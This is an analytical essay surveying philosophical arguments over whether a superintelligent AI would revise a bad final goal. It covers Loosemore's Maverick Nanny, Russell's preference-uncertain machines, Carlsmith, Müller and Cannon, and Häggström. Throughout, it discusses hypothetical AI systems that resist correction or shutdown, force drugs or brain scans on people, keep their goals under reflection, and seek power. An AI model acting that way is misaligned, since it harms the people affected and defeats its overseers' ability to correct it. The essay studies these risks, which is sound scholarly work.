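Seven billion people do show that minds of this kind can work. They are weaker evidence that such minds would be safe, because some of them have been tyrants. The swarm also has to acquire its constraints somehow, and if it formed the wrong ones, it would settle just as smoothly on a wrong aim. Even the right constraints are weak by design, so enough of them together can override any other, including the one that represents consent. Still, Loosemore was right that the logical design is not the only one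 available, and his swarm looks far more like the neural networks developers now train than the Canonical Logical AI does.

### By whose standard is it an error?

When Loosemore's paper appeared on LessWrong, critics immediately disputed the third step. The first commenter in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* agrees that the doctrine is crazy but denies that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser holds it. In the two men's view, the AI understands the protests and updates its beliefs, so it knows that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake. It even predicts that people will be very unhappy in the seconds before the drip goes in. These beliefs don't change what it does because they have no bearing on its goal.

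Another reader in the thread proposes that Loosemore's real complaint is about goal infallibility. Suppose engineers build the Nanny to make human brain chemistry resemble a state recorded in its training data. It might readily accept advice about drugs and doses, but no argument about true happiness or human rights could convince it that it had misread its goal, because the goal is defined only in terms of brain chemistry.

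A protest can show this machine that the drip won't produce the right chemistry, in which case it will look for a better drug. A protest can also show it that its makers meant something else by "happy", but that would change its plans only if it also aimed to do what they meant, and they failed to give it that aim. The goal is an error by the makers' standard but not by the machine's own.

Loosemore replied that the doctrine was only his short name for what Yudkowsky and others explicitly say their AI would do, which is to stick to the literal reading of its goal despite massive evidence that the reading is absurd. He added that Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose work the paper criticises, had accepted in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the machines they were all discussing. A reader then pointed out that the doctrine seemed to have two versions. In one, the machine does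 something foolish because it thinks it is correct. In the other, it realises the act is foolish but is "tragically compelled" to do it anyway. Loosemore answered that he saw no substantial difference and had meant something close to the second.

But Loosemore's charge of inconsistency applies only to the first kind of machine, which holds a belief about its own reasoning that conflicts with other things it knows. The second kind agrees with its makers about every fact, including that they botched its goal, and its knowledge that it is fallible contradicts none of its other beliefs. The phrase "tragically compelled" brings back the ghost in the machine by implying a better self that wishes it could stop. If Omohundro was agreeing to the second version, he conceded only that the machines under discussion have fixed goals.

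Loosemore has a better reply elsewhere in the thread. Everyone agrees that a clever agent revises its instrumental goals when they clash with the evidence, so he asks why the final goal should be exempt. A defender can answer that the agent revises an instrumental goal because it may fail to serve the final goal, and there is no higher goal for the final goal to fail. One reader also argues that if the machine can change what it values, its real fixed value is the process by which it makes those changes.

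This conclusion is hasty, as a further comment shows. All programs follow their code, including those that crash, but nobody concludes that a crashed program had the goal of crashing. "Goal" means something narrower than "whatever the code leads to", and whether a machine has one permanent top goal depends on how its engineers build it. Loosemore would rather give no goal that status and use many contextual constraints to guard against drift. His critics have not proved that this is impossible. But the builders would have to choose that design, and in his paper he makes the stronger claim that even the worst-designed logical AI would make the change by itself.

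That claim, the fifth step, fails for a machine with a fixed final goal. On Bostrom's argument, such a machine would judge any rewrite of itself by the goal it already has. A new version that respected people's objections would produce less of the recorded brain chemistry, so the machine has a reason not to make the change.

Loosemore also has a second defence. He grants in the thread that certain planning mechanisms "absolutely" would produce the crazy behaviour, but he expects them never to reach superintelligence, because a machine that behaved like that throughout its development would never learn enough to outsmart anyone. This argument is reasonable for a bad planner, but a good planner with a bad final goal has no such handicap. If its goal is to put everyone on the drip, learning chemistry, medicine and persuasion would help it. Its makers might still notice the flaw early and stop,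 but that would depend on their vigilance rather than on any limit to what the machine could learn.

### The foreman and the factory

We would rightly call a person stupid for behaving like the Maverick Nanny, but Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, explains in *The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot* why the same inference fails for a machine. He imagines owning a paperclip factory and casually telling the foreman to improve efficiency while he is away. The foreman responds with a plan to take over the country, turn its economy over to paperclips and invade the neighbours for their iron. Armstrong would conclude that the foreman was an idiot, and therefore no threat. He could not conclude this about a superintelligent AI that produced the same plan after he had casually programmed it to improve efficiency, because the AI probably knows exactly what he meant to program.

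The inference works for the foreman because he has ordinary wants, like the employee with the badly worded order, so the most likely explanation of his plan is that he misunderstood. With an AI, another possible explanation is that it understood and wanted something else.

Armstrong allows one exception, an AI whose makers have successfully programmed it to do what they mean. He considers this "basically the whole of the challenge". One of his readers thought it was less difficult and proposed that the AI build a predictive model of its owner's psychology and check each plan against it. If a plan met the stated goal but the model predicted that the owner would reject it, the AI would wait until it had resolved the conflict. Another participant answered that a skilled human rules lawyer could satisfy every such formal condition and still bring about something quite different. The reader replied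 that a programmer can write a program to calculate the billionth digit of pi without knowing it in advance.

The builders indeed don't need to know beforehand which plans people would reject. But the program can work from an exact definition of pi, and nobody has an exact definition of what an owner would reject. That depends on how the AI describes the plan, how much of it the owner understands, and whether anyone has been tampering with his brain.

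The order of events makes this harder, because the builders have to install the machine's instructions while it is still too simple to understand them. They could tell it to adopt the goal they really meant once it is clever enough to work out what that was. But when they install this instruction, "what we really meant" can only refer to some stand-in that they know how to specify, and the mature machine inherits the stand-in. By the time it could explain their error in detail, it has no motive to correct it. Defenders of the scenario sum this up as "the genie knows but doesn't care". So there was a misunderstanding after all, but it happened when the builders set the goal, long before the machine became clever.

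Developers now begin by training an AI on a vast amount of human writing, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, so it has to understand ideas such as helpfulness and honesty before further training shapes its conduct. He cites the slogan and accepts its point, but he thinks that learning these ideas early makes them more likely to become part of the AI's motives. This makes the argument from timing much weaker. Developers no longer have to specify a stand-in for honesty in code, though they still have to make sure that training leads the AI to value honesty itself and not something similar.

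### A machine that would notice

Loosemore's argument holds for a different kind of machine. Stuart Russell has proposed building AIs that aim to satisfy people's preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine treats an instruction as evidence of what people want, along with their choices, their complaints and any attempt to switch it off. The literal reading of "make us happy" is then a hypothesis that the machine can find to be false by its own standard.

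An example with invented numbers shows how much this changes. Suppose that drugging everyone is worth 10 if people literally want the most pleasure possible, and −1,000 if they don't. Doing nothing is worth 0. Asking people first reveals which is true but reduces the value of the outcome by 1.

A machine that is 90% confident in the literal reading calculates the expected score for drugging people immediately as 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91. If it asks first, it has a 90% chance of going ahead and gaining 10, and a 10% chance of dropping the plan and gaining nothing. Asking subtracts 1 point, which leaves an expected score of 8. A machine with the literal goal built in scores 10 for drugging people whatever they meant, so asking only lowers its score to 9.

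| Machine | Drug people at once | Ask first | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain what people want, 90% confident in the literal reading | −91 | 8 | Ask |
| Literal goal fixed | 10 | 9 | Drug |

Suppose that the makers protest before either machine has acted, and that people who wanted the drugs would protest 5% of the time, while people who didn't would protest 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a machine that was 90% confident in the literal reading should now be only about 32% confident. For the uncertain machine, the value of immediate drugging falls from −91 to about −675. The fixed-goal machine can calculate the same 32%, but the value it assigns to drugging them is still 10. The protest that Loosemore describes in his second step is therefore good evidence for both machines of what their makers meant, but it lowers the value of drugging only for the uncertain one.

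The uncertain machine also has weaknesses. With these numbers, it asks only if it is less than 99.9% confident, because above that it expects to lose more by asking than by taking the risk. A machine that had wrongly become 99.95% confident would go ahead with the drugs. How easily it becomes that confident depends on the assumptions its builders gave it about how people's words and actions reveal their wishes, and these are no easier to get right than a goal.

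Carlsmith raises two related problems. First, an AI that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to find out by means they would never permit, such as scanning their brains. In the example, if a forced scan carried a penalty of 0.5 and gave the same answer, the machine would prefer the scan to asking, by 8.5 to 8. A well-built machine would include people's dislike of forced scans in the penalty, but it has to know about the dislike and weight it correctly before it has finished learning what people want. Second, the machine's uncertainty may run out. It has a reason to defer to people only while they can tell it something about their preferences that it doesn't already know. Once it thinks it has learned everything, it may stop accepting correction, and then nobody could fix anything it had learned wrongly.

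### Motives with room for error

Carlsmith would rather not rely on the machine's final goal at all. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs built by anything like current methods will have strange, inhuman motives and that a superintelligence with such motives would be fatal. Carlsmith accepts much of this. He agrees that if an AI optimises the long-term future extremely hard for goals that are even slightly wrong, the result is probably worthless to people. He concludes that nobody should try to build that kind of AI and that developers should aim for one that follows instructions safely. He thinks such an AI can have flawed and rather alien motives without disaster.

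His reason is that a machine that maximises happiness ranks whole futures, while the AI he has in mind judges individual actions. Searching for the highest-scoring future exposes any flaw in the machine's idea of happiness. Carlsmith's AI checks whether each action would follow its instructions, and rejects those that would not. It does not try to maximise total instruction-following over time. A machine that did might force people to issue easy orders, or resist being switched off because it could not obey anyone once off. Carlsmith's AI would shut down when instructed, even though this ends its obedience.

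He compares sorting unfamiliar photographs into cats and other things with producing the most cat-like image possible. A slightly odd concept of a cat may be good enough for sorting, but the second task pushes the concept to its extreme, where any oddity is likely to show. He argues that refusing forbidden actions is more like sorting. He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some strange cases. This AI could still be safe, as long as the two concepts also agree in situations where a lie would help it seize power.

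Told to make people happy, an AI of this kind would check whether putting them on drips against their will followed that instruction. It would know that it did not, since understanding what people mean is the one ability both sides agree a superintelligence would have. The design resembles the one Loosemore had in mind, in which many considerations can block a plan and no single goal controls the machine. But he expected the machine to arrive at this design unaided, while Carlsmith expects that developers will have to build it, test it and limit the machine's opportunities to do harm while they learn whether it works.

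Carlsmith acknowledges that people will want AIs that pursue long-term results, such as making a lot of money over ten years, and that a powerful search for results puts pressure on every rule in its way. If the rules forbid the drip, the machine may find a substitute they don't cover. A big enough prize will outweigh a weak motive to obey the rules, but too strong a motive may make the machine so cautious about breaking them that it is useless. Carlsmith knows of no argument that small flaws in this kind of motive lead to catastrophe in the way that small flaws in a maximiser's goal do. Still, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives to turn down chances at power.

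## The Go-playing machine: would an unstoppable intelligence question its own goals?

Loosemore expected a superintelligence to repair a bad goal because it would find a contradiction in its own design. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon give a different reason to expect this in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They argue that a machine could escape human control only if it could step back from its task and consider the wider situation, and that such a machine could also ask whether the task is worth doing. Their example is an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go.

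### One word, two meanings

Müller and Cannon, philosophers at Eindhoven University of Technology, reduce the standard case for AI as an existential risk (a risk of human extinction) to two premises. The first, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that such a machine might have more or less any goal. It might therefore have one that is incompatible with human survival.

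They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim concerns general intelligence, the whole range of things people do with their minds, which a superintelligence would do much better. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end. Bostrom says in his 2012 paper that he uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense. If so, an argument that combines the two premises equivocates, like one that uses "bank" to mean a lender in one premise and the side of a river in the other.

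The argument might still work if "intelligence" had a single meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon first take it to mean general intelligence, and find that this makes the orthogonality thesis hard to believe. People reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them on ethical grounds. Someone raised to count grains of sand could wonder why she was doing it, and stop. An intellect far beyond hers should be able to do the same.

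If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, the singularity claim becomes doubtful, because programs such as AlphaGo already have superhuman instrumental intelligence within a game and threaten nobody. A defender could reply that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, so a superintelligence has both. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of the machine's mind, and the rest might still affect its goals.

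The case for danger can rest on a weaker second premise, however. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean roughly that training a very capable AI does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. To defeat this version, Müller and Cannon would have to show that general intelligence reliably leads a machine away from dangerous goals, not just that it includes the ability to think about goals.

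### Stepping out of the game

They think it does more because of what they call frames. A frame is the set of things an agent treats as relevant to what it is doing. A chess program's frame is a digital board of 64 squares, and the program has no information about the electricity it runs on or what the pieces look like. Omohundro, who discussed Loosemore's doctrine with him, once imagined a chess computer that works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would improve its play. Müller and Cannon point out that this computer becomes dangerous only once it considers things outside the frame of chess moves.

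Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his order, and his problem stays much the same throughout the battle. The general has to keep deciding what the problem is, and she may see that it is better to lose this battle in order to win the war. Müller and Cannon say that only a machine with the general's kind of intelligence could threaten humanity. They see no reason why such a machine would expand what it considers to include power stations and human psychology but never its own goal.

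People who fear the improved AlphaGo, "AlphaGo+++", say it can think that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they say it can't think that some things are more important than winning at Go, that world domination would involve suffering, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon find the line between these two sets of thoughts arbitrary.

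The general is not a very good example for their purpose. She gives up the battle for the sake of the war, so she revises an instrumental goal to serve a higher one that doesn't change. In the example, she never asks whether her country ought to be fighting. They also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. But the adult already cares about the child's enjoyment, and stepping back from the board reminds him of it. If AlphaGo+++ steps back in the same way, it will find nothing else it cares about, because by assumption it cares only about Go.

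The thoughts on the first list also differ from most of those on the second in that they help the machine win. This distinction isn't arbitrary for a machine that thinks in order to win, although it remains to be shown that a general intelligence could be such a machine.

### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon list four ways a defender could explain why a superintelligence keeps a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but not do so. It might reflect without ever revising its goal, or revise it and then fail to act on the new one. They reject all four explanations because humans sometimes do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

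Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, went through the list later that year in a reply titled *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021). He agrees that the first explanation fails, since a superintelligence can by definition do any intellectual work that people can. He also rejects the last one, because in AI research a machine's goal is whatever it acts to bring about. He leaves the second open. A superintelligence would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals, but how often it would examine its final goal may depend on its design.

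His defence rests on the third explanation, that the machine would reflect on its goal but almost never change it. This is Bostrom's argument for the stability of a friendly machine, applied to a paperclip maximiser that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The machine can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, and by that measure keeping its present goal is nearly always better. Häggström calls the result goal integrity. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists goal integrity among the instrumental goals in what it calls the field's "standard model".

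Häggström gives an exception to this "nearly always". A stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its source code. It threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser rewrites its own goal. If the maximiser complies, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. Refusing would leave almost no paperclips, so the maximiser gives up its goal because doing so leads to more of them. Häggström notes that the example works under the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under a newer, more controversial theory intended partly to make agents immune to blackmail.

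So a superintelligence can change its final goal. But this one changes it under threat, not because anybody persuaded it that ecosystems matter more.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine could not broaden its view and see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have been a paperclip maximiser. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal by such and such a standard, then pursue that". This answer defends the thesis by definition, but it leaves open whether people are more likely to build a true maximiser or a machine with the "until" clause.

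### Thinking a thought and accepting it

Müller and Cannon's claim that some thoughts are not "accessible" to AlphaGo+++ is ambiguous. Häggström calls a statement weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. Every thought on their second list is weakly accessible, because people can consider it and a superintelligence can consider whatever people can.

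Strong accessibility does not always grow with intelligence. Häggström's example is the statement that the moon is made of green cheese, which a more intelligent mind is less likely to accept because it is false. So if AlphaGo+++ never concludes that killing all humans has negative utility, the reason may be that the statement is false when "utility" means only games of Go won, as it does for this machine.

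The distinction gives different results for different thoughts on Müller and Cannon's lists.

| Thought | Would a pure Go-winner accept it? | Effect on its plans |
|---|---|---|
| I can't win if somebody turns me off | Yes | It protects its power supply |
| World domination would make others suffer | Yes, as a prediction | None, unless the sufferers might get in the way |
| Stabbing the human would hurt her, so I should avoid it | Only the first half | None, unless stabbing her would cost it games |
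| Keeping a promise is better than breaking it | Only where keeping it helps to win | It keeps promises while they are useful |
| Some things matter more than winning at Go | As a report of what people believe | None, unless people act on the belief |

Several thoughts that Müller and Cannon say the machine could not have are thus plain facts that it would need to know in order to dominate anyone. They are right that it would be absurd for a world-conquering machine not to know that conquest hurts, but defenders of the scenario can accept that it would know this.

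Häggström also suggests that people's flexibility about their goals is partly confusion, since we do not know clearly what we want and outside forces easily influence us. He thinks the closest human parallel to the machine's single-mindedness is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for the next dose. This part of his reply is speculative. Humans are the only undisputed general intelligences observed so far, and if they lack clear final goals, that is some evidence that general intelligence can exist without such goals, but hardly evidence that a greater intelligence would have them.

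When readers raised such objections online, the two philosophers conceded some points. They said they had meant that a superintelligence would definitely be out of control, and agreed that the argument for risk might not need so strong a claim. They insisted that they had not denied the risk, only failed to find a sound argument for it. They still held that the orthogonality thesis, as they read it, implies that an agent cannot even consider whether a world with much pleasure is better than one with much pain. That reading is too strong, since the thesis concerns which goals an agent can have, not which statements it can examine. They also admitted that they had no theory of how goals are related, or of whether some goal must stay fixed before an agent can judge anything. Without such a theory, it is hard to say what AlphaGo+++ would use to judge Go.

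### If there are moral facts

Häggström first interprets "negative utility" and "better" in terms of the machine's own goal. He then adds a meaning missing from his table, that the words might refer to something independent of anyone's goals. According to moral realism, they do, because there are moral facts that are true whatever anybody wants.

An independent moral standard would not be enough by itself to stop the machine. A Go machine could be certain that killing everyone would break more of the Ten Commandments than sparing them, and still do it, because it cares about Go and not about the commandments. Häggström therefore says that three things would all have to be true: an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and discovering it compels the agent to act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order.

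Häggström doubts that the Tall Order holds, but concedes that if it did, most of his reasoning would fail. His answer to Lindenfors assumed that a machine can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, while the Tall Order implies that no sufficiently intelligent machine can. He had therefore relied on part of the theory he was defending, and he admits to "a bit of circularity".

The concession may be larger than it needs to be. The third part of the Tall Order resembles the ethical view called moral internalism, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has some motivation to do it. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024) that this is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and that it cannot be used to predict what clever agents will do. The usual test case is the amoralist, who might be an excellent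 professor of ethics and have no motivation to behave well. A strong internalist can accept that such a professor exists, but would say that his "ought" is not sincere or that he lacks the real concept. If a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies only that its remark was not a genuine moral judgement, which Dung observes is not comforting.

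The Tall Order therefore also needs the claim that enough intelligence produces sincere moral judgement, not just expert knowledge of what sincere people would say. Few philosophers argue for that, and even the less demanding premises, moral realism and internalism, are disputed. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung expects the share to be smaller, because he thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also claim only that a psychologically normal or practically rational person would be motivated by their moral judgements, and a superintelligence might be neither.

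A morally motivated superintelligence could still be dangerous to people. Müller and Cannon mention, without endorsing them, arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome. Häggström recalls a passage in which Bostrom supposes that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that followed this morality would turn all available matter into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are inefficient by that measure. As a compromise, Bostrom suggested giving up nearly all of the accessible universe and keeping the Milky Way for ourselves.

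Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström a way to picture the options between these extremes. A machine that revises its goals moves through a space of possible goals until it reaches one that it no longer tries to change. It can settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, and in only one place if the Tall Order holds, but there might instead be a handful of places. For instance, a consistent egoism and a consistent concern for everyone could both survive any amount of reflection, and the goal a machine settled on would then depend on the goal it started with. I find no argument in this literature that rules out the intermediate case, and builders would still have to choose the starting goal well.

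Häggström's final defence is that as long as the Tall Order might be false, it lowers the chance of catastrophe without removing it. If someone gave the Tall Order a 30% chance of being true, assumed that it would make machines safe, and put the risk at 10% if it is false, the overall risk would be 7%. This is correct, but almost any premise has some chance of being true, so showing that a risk is above zero establishes very little. Häggström knows this, and adds that his own estimate for the next hundred years is about 10%.

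### Can anyone build intelligence without values?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that an intelligence with a simple fixed goal could exist, which the dispute has so far taken for granted. She writes in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure intelligence that exists before somebody gives it goals. She argues that human intelligence depends on people's goals and values, their sense of self and the society around them. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, also records her complaint that people treat intelligence as if it happened only in the brain, apart from the body and its surroundings.

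She expects the goals of a generally intelligent AI to develop through a social and cultural upbringing, much as ours do. In a newspaper article, Mitchell (2019) added that common sense, values and social judgement would temper the machine's pursuit of its objectives, because general intelligence can't exist without them.

Mitchell and Stuart Russell debated this publicly. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, Mitchell said that a machine which used up all the energy in the universe on some simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so nobody should call it superhumanly intelligent. Russell answered with the orthogonality thesis and the difficulty of writing down what "good" means. The write-up concludes that they were using "intelligent" for different concepts, which is also Müller and Cannon's diagnosis.

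Mitchell may well be entitled to her use of the word, but a definition does not stop a machine, as Yudkowsky remarked to Harris. Her argument depends on the factual claim that whatever makes a machine able to outmanoeuvre people also gives it tolerable values. We can't simply insert goals into a machine, but this does not support her claim, because the same difficulty is why Yudkowsky fears that a machine would end up with random goals.

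The human evidence for the factual claim is suggestive. The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and proposes that learning to respond to a situation's moral features and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. In a summary of his paper, Dung also reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. But people share a biology and usually grow up among other people, so a correlation among them may come from what they share rather than from intelligence itself. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) raises a separate difficulty. If we counted the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as part of intelligence, as the paper suggests, an intelligent agent could decide to resist its assignments, possibly including the good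 ones.

*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a short argument by Yudkowsky that intelligence and values must be separable. How many paperclips each action would lead to is a purely factual question. If something can answer it, an engineer can build an agent that seeks paperclips by connecting the answers to a machine's controls. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong gives the theoretical example of AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an agent that maximises whatever reward it is given. Müller and Cannon reply that AIXI has no way to revise its rewards, so it does not show what an agent that could revise them would do. AIXI does show that nothing in the mathematics of pursuing goals requires that ability, but it shows little about real machines because it needs more computation than any of them could perform.

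Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects that no physical machine could answer Yudkowsky's factual question by working through the possibilities. With about 30 moves available at each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> ways, which is more than the number of particles in the universe, and the real world is far less tidy. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore almost everything, and Heylighen says that its values determine what it ignores. An animal notices food and danger and little else. In his view, language models learn what is relevant from human writing and pick up human values in the process. If asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production, such a model might consider new materials, but he puts the probability of its suggesting human flesh at zero.

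His argument is the most interesting recent attack on the orthogonality thesis, because it would explain why intelligence and values go together rather than just noting that they do in humans. But it establishes less than he claims. A machine does need some way to tell promising options from hopeless ones, and AlphaGo has one that concerns only winning. It learned which moves are worth examining and which positions are likely to win, and that let it play superhuman Go while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. A paperclip maximiser would likewise need a sense of what matters for making paperclips, but that need not include pity.

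Heylighen could answer that the world is not a board game, and that human culture is the only available source of such a filter for it. This is plausible for systems that learn mainly by imitating text. But developers also train these systems by reinforcement, and Dung points out that reinforcement learning works with almost any reward, citing reward hacking as an illustration. He leaves open whether a machine could acquire all of a superintelligence's abilities from just any reward. If it couldn't, the training that produced those abilities would put some limits on its goals.

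Heylighen also argues that a maximiser would get lost in listing everything that could obstruct it, from hurricanes and termites to nesting birds. But it wouldn't need a complete list. Armies and companies overcome opponents without one, and a machine would only have to deal with enough of the obstacles, not all of them. Heylighen still warns against letting AI agents copy themselves, because selection among the copies could give them values of their own that conflict with ours.

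### Knowing what people meant and changing one's mind

Most of this debate has conflated the ability to understand what people meant by an instruction or a goal with the ability to revise one's own final goal on ethical grounds. Müller and Cannon move from the first to the second when they cite Yampolskiy's paradox of the superintelligent machine without common sense in support of an argument about ethical reflection.

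The ability to understand what others want and the ability to question one's own goals can exist separately. A good swindler knows exactly what his victims hope for, but knowing this doesn't reform him. A conscientious person may rethink her whole life after reading a philosophy book and still misunderstand what her employer wanted.

As critics usually put it, the consistency objection is about the first ability. Here, power is strong evidence of understanding, at least in a machine that gets its way by persuasion or deceit, because it could do neither without knowing what people want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality or instructions. It reports that a current language model, asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, immediately refused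 for the right moral reasons.

But the first ability shows only that the machine would know better. To conclude that it would stop, the critic must also show that it has the second ability, would use it, and would reach a conclusion that suits us. Being unstoppable is much weaker evidence for these claims than for the first ability, because a machine can win with a bad final goal, whereas a poor understanding of its opponents would keep it from winning.

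The second ability would not make a machine do what people meant, either. Suppose an owner asks for a thousand paperclips, and the machine understands her perfectly but then reflects on its goals and concludes that the steel ought to go to hospitals. Even if the machine is right, it has not done what she asked. To do what she meant, a machine must understand her and have a stable motive to act on that understanding. Free-ranging ethical reflection could undermine that motive as easily as provide it.

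## The stronger chess player: what can be predicted about a superior mind?

Müller and Cannon judge AlphaGo+++ by what a thoughtful person would conclude in its place. Some defenders of the paperclip scenario answer, along the lines of Harris's comparison with chimpanzees, that people can't judge a mind so far above their own. Yet they also confidently predict that a superintelligence would defeat us. They need to explain how we can predict the outcome of a mind's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves, and their usual example is chess.

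### The wall across the future

The idea that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds owes much to Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, reported that writers of technically careful science fiction increasingly felt an opaque wall across the future. A novelist can't write down the thoughts of a character much cleverer than she is. According to the introduction to a reprint, *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge held that no current model of reality is good enough to predict what happens after superhuman minds arrive.

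However, in the abstract of *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge forecasts that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. So he predicted an outcome beyond the limit he had set on prediction, though not the steps leading to it. This is not absurd, since a rat that can't follow a conversation still does well by expecting people to leave scraps near their kitchens.

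Yudkowsky tried to explain how such predictions work in two essays from 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, he asks what it means for him to believe that Kasparov is better at chess than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". He does not play well enough to tell the two apart by their moves. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief affects only the outcome he expects, which is that Kasparov will win.

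He compares this to a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way the friend will turn at any junction, but he can predict that the car will end up at the airport, and he would predict the same if the friend lived on the other side of town. To predict this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the streets.

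A reader quoted in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objects that unpredictable steps with a predictable result are not a mark of intelligence, because a fair coin has both. Nobody can predict a single toss, yet anyone can predict that a long run of tosses will come out close to half heads. This is a good objection, but the forecast about the coin holds for a different reason than the forecast that the friend will reach the airport. The friend corrects for whatever gets in his way, so if somebody closes a road, he finds another route. The coin comes out close to half heads only because the great majority of long sequences do. If somebody slips ten extra heads into the record, it does not produce ten extra tails to make up for them.

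### Surprise and skill

Yudkowsky's other essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, distinguishes a strong player's unpredictability from randomness. He imagines replacing Kasparov with a machine that picks each move at random, using the probabilities Yudkowsky would assign to Kasparov's next move. If those probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that moves given a 10% chance turn up 10% of the time, the machine would surprise Yudkowsky as often as Kasparov does, but it would play far worse.

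Some readers objected that a well-calibrated guesser would give dreadful moves almost no chance, so the machine would almost never make them. But a weak player can't tell which strange moves are dreadful. Suppose that on each turn he gives a 5% chance to moves that look odd to him. Kasparov plays an odd-looking move when it works, while the machine plays one 5% of the time whatever the position. In a game of 40 moves, the machine has an 87% chance of playing at least one, and most of the odd-looking moves it plays will be blunders.

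Yudkowsky also wrote that the more a superior opponent's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. One reader pointed out that an opponent who moves at random would surprise him too, and each surprise should then make him more confident of winning. Both are right, because a surprising move can be evidence of strength or weakness, depending on what the observer already knows about the player.

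It is reasonable to assume hidden reasons behind a foolish-looking act only when there is plenty of other evidence of skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that once in 1,000 moves a master leaves her queen where the opponent can take it, always as part of a plan, while someone moving at random does so once in 20. An observer who was 95% sure he was watching a master should be only about 28% sure after seeing her do it. An observer who was 99.99% sure, because he had seen her win hundreds of games, should still be 99.5% sure and start looking for the plan.

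### A forecast from two ratings

Chess federations have a formula for this kind of forecast. It comes from the physicist Arpad Elo, whose system gives every player a rating based on past results. If D is the first player's rating minus the second player's, the first player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 800 points, 10<sup>−800/400</sup> is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should collect about 99 points, perhaps by winning 98 and drawing two.

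| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 200 | 0.760 |
| 400 | 0.909 |
| 800 | 0.990 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

A beginner who knows only the two ratings can make this forecast, although he couldn't predict the stronger player's next move. If he could predict all her moves, he could play them himself and be as strong as she is.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns the same idea into a proof about superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. This contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can precisely and consistently predict such a system's specific actions, even if they know its final goal.

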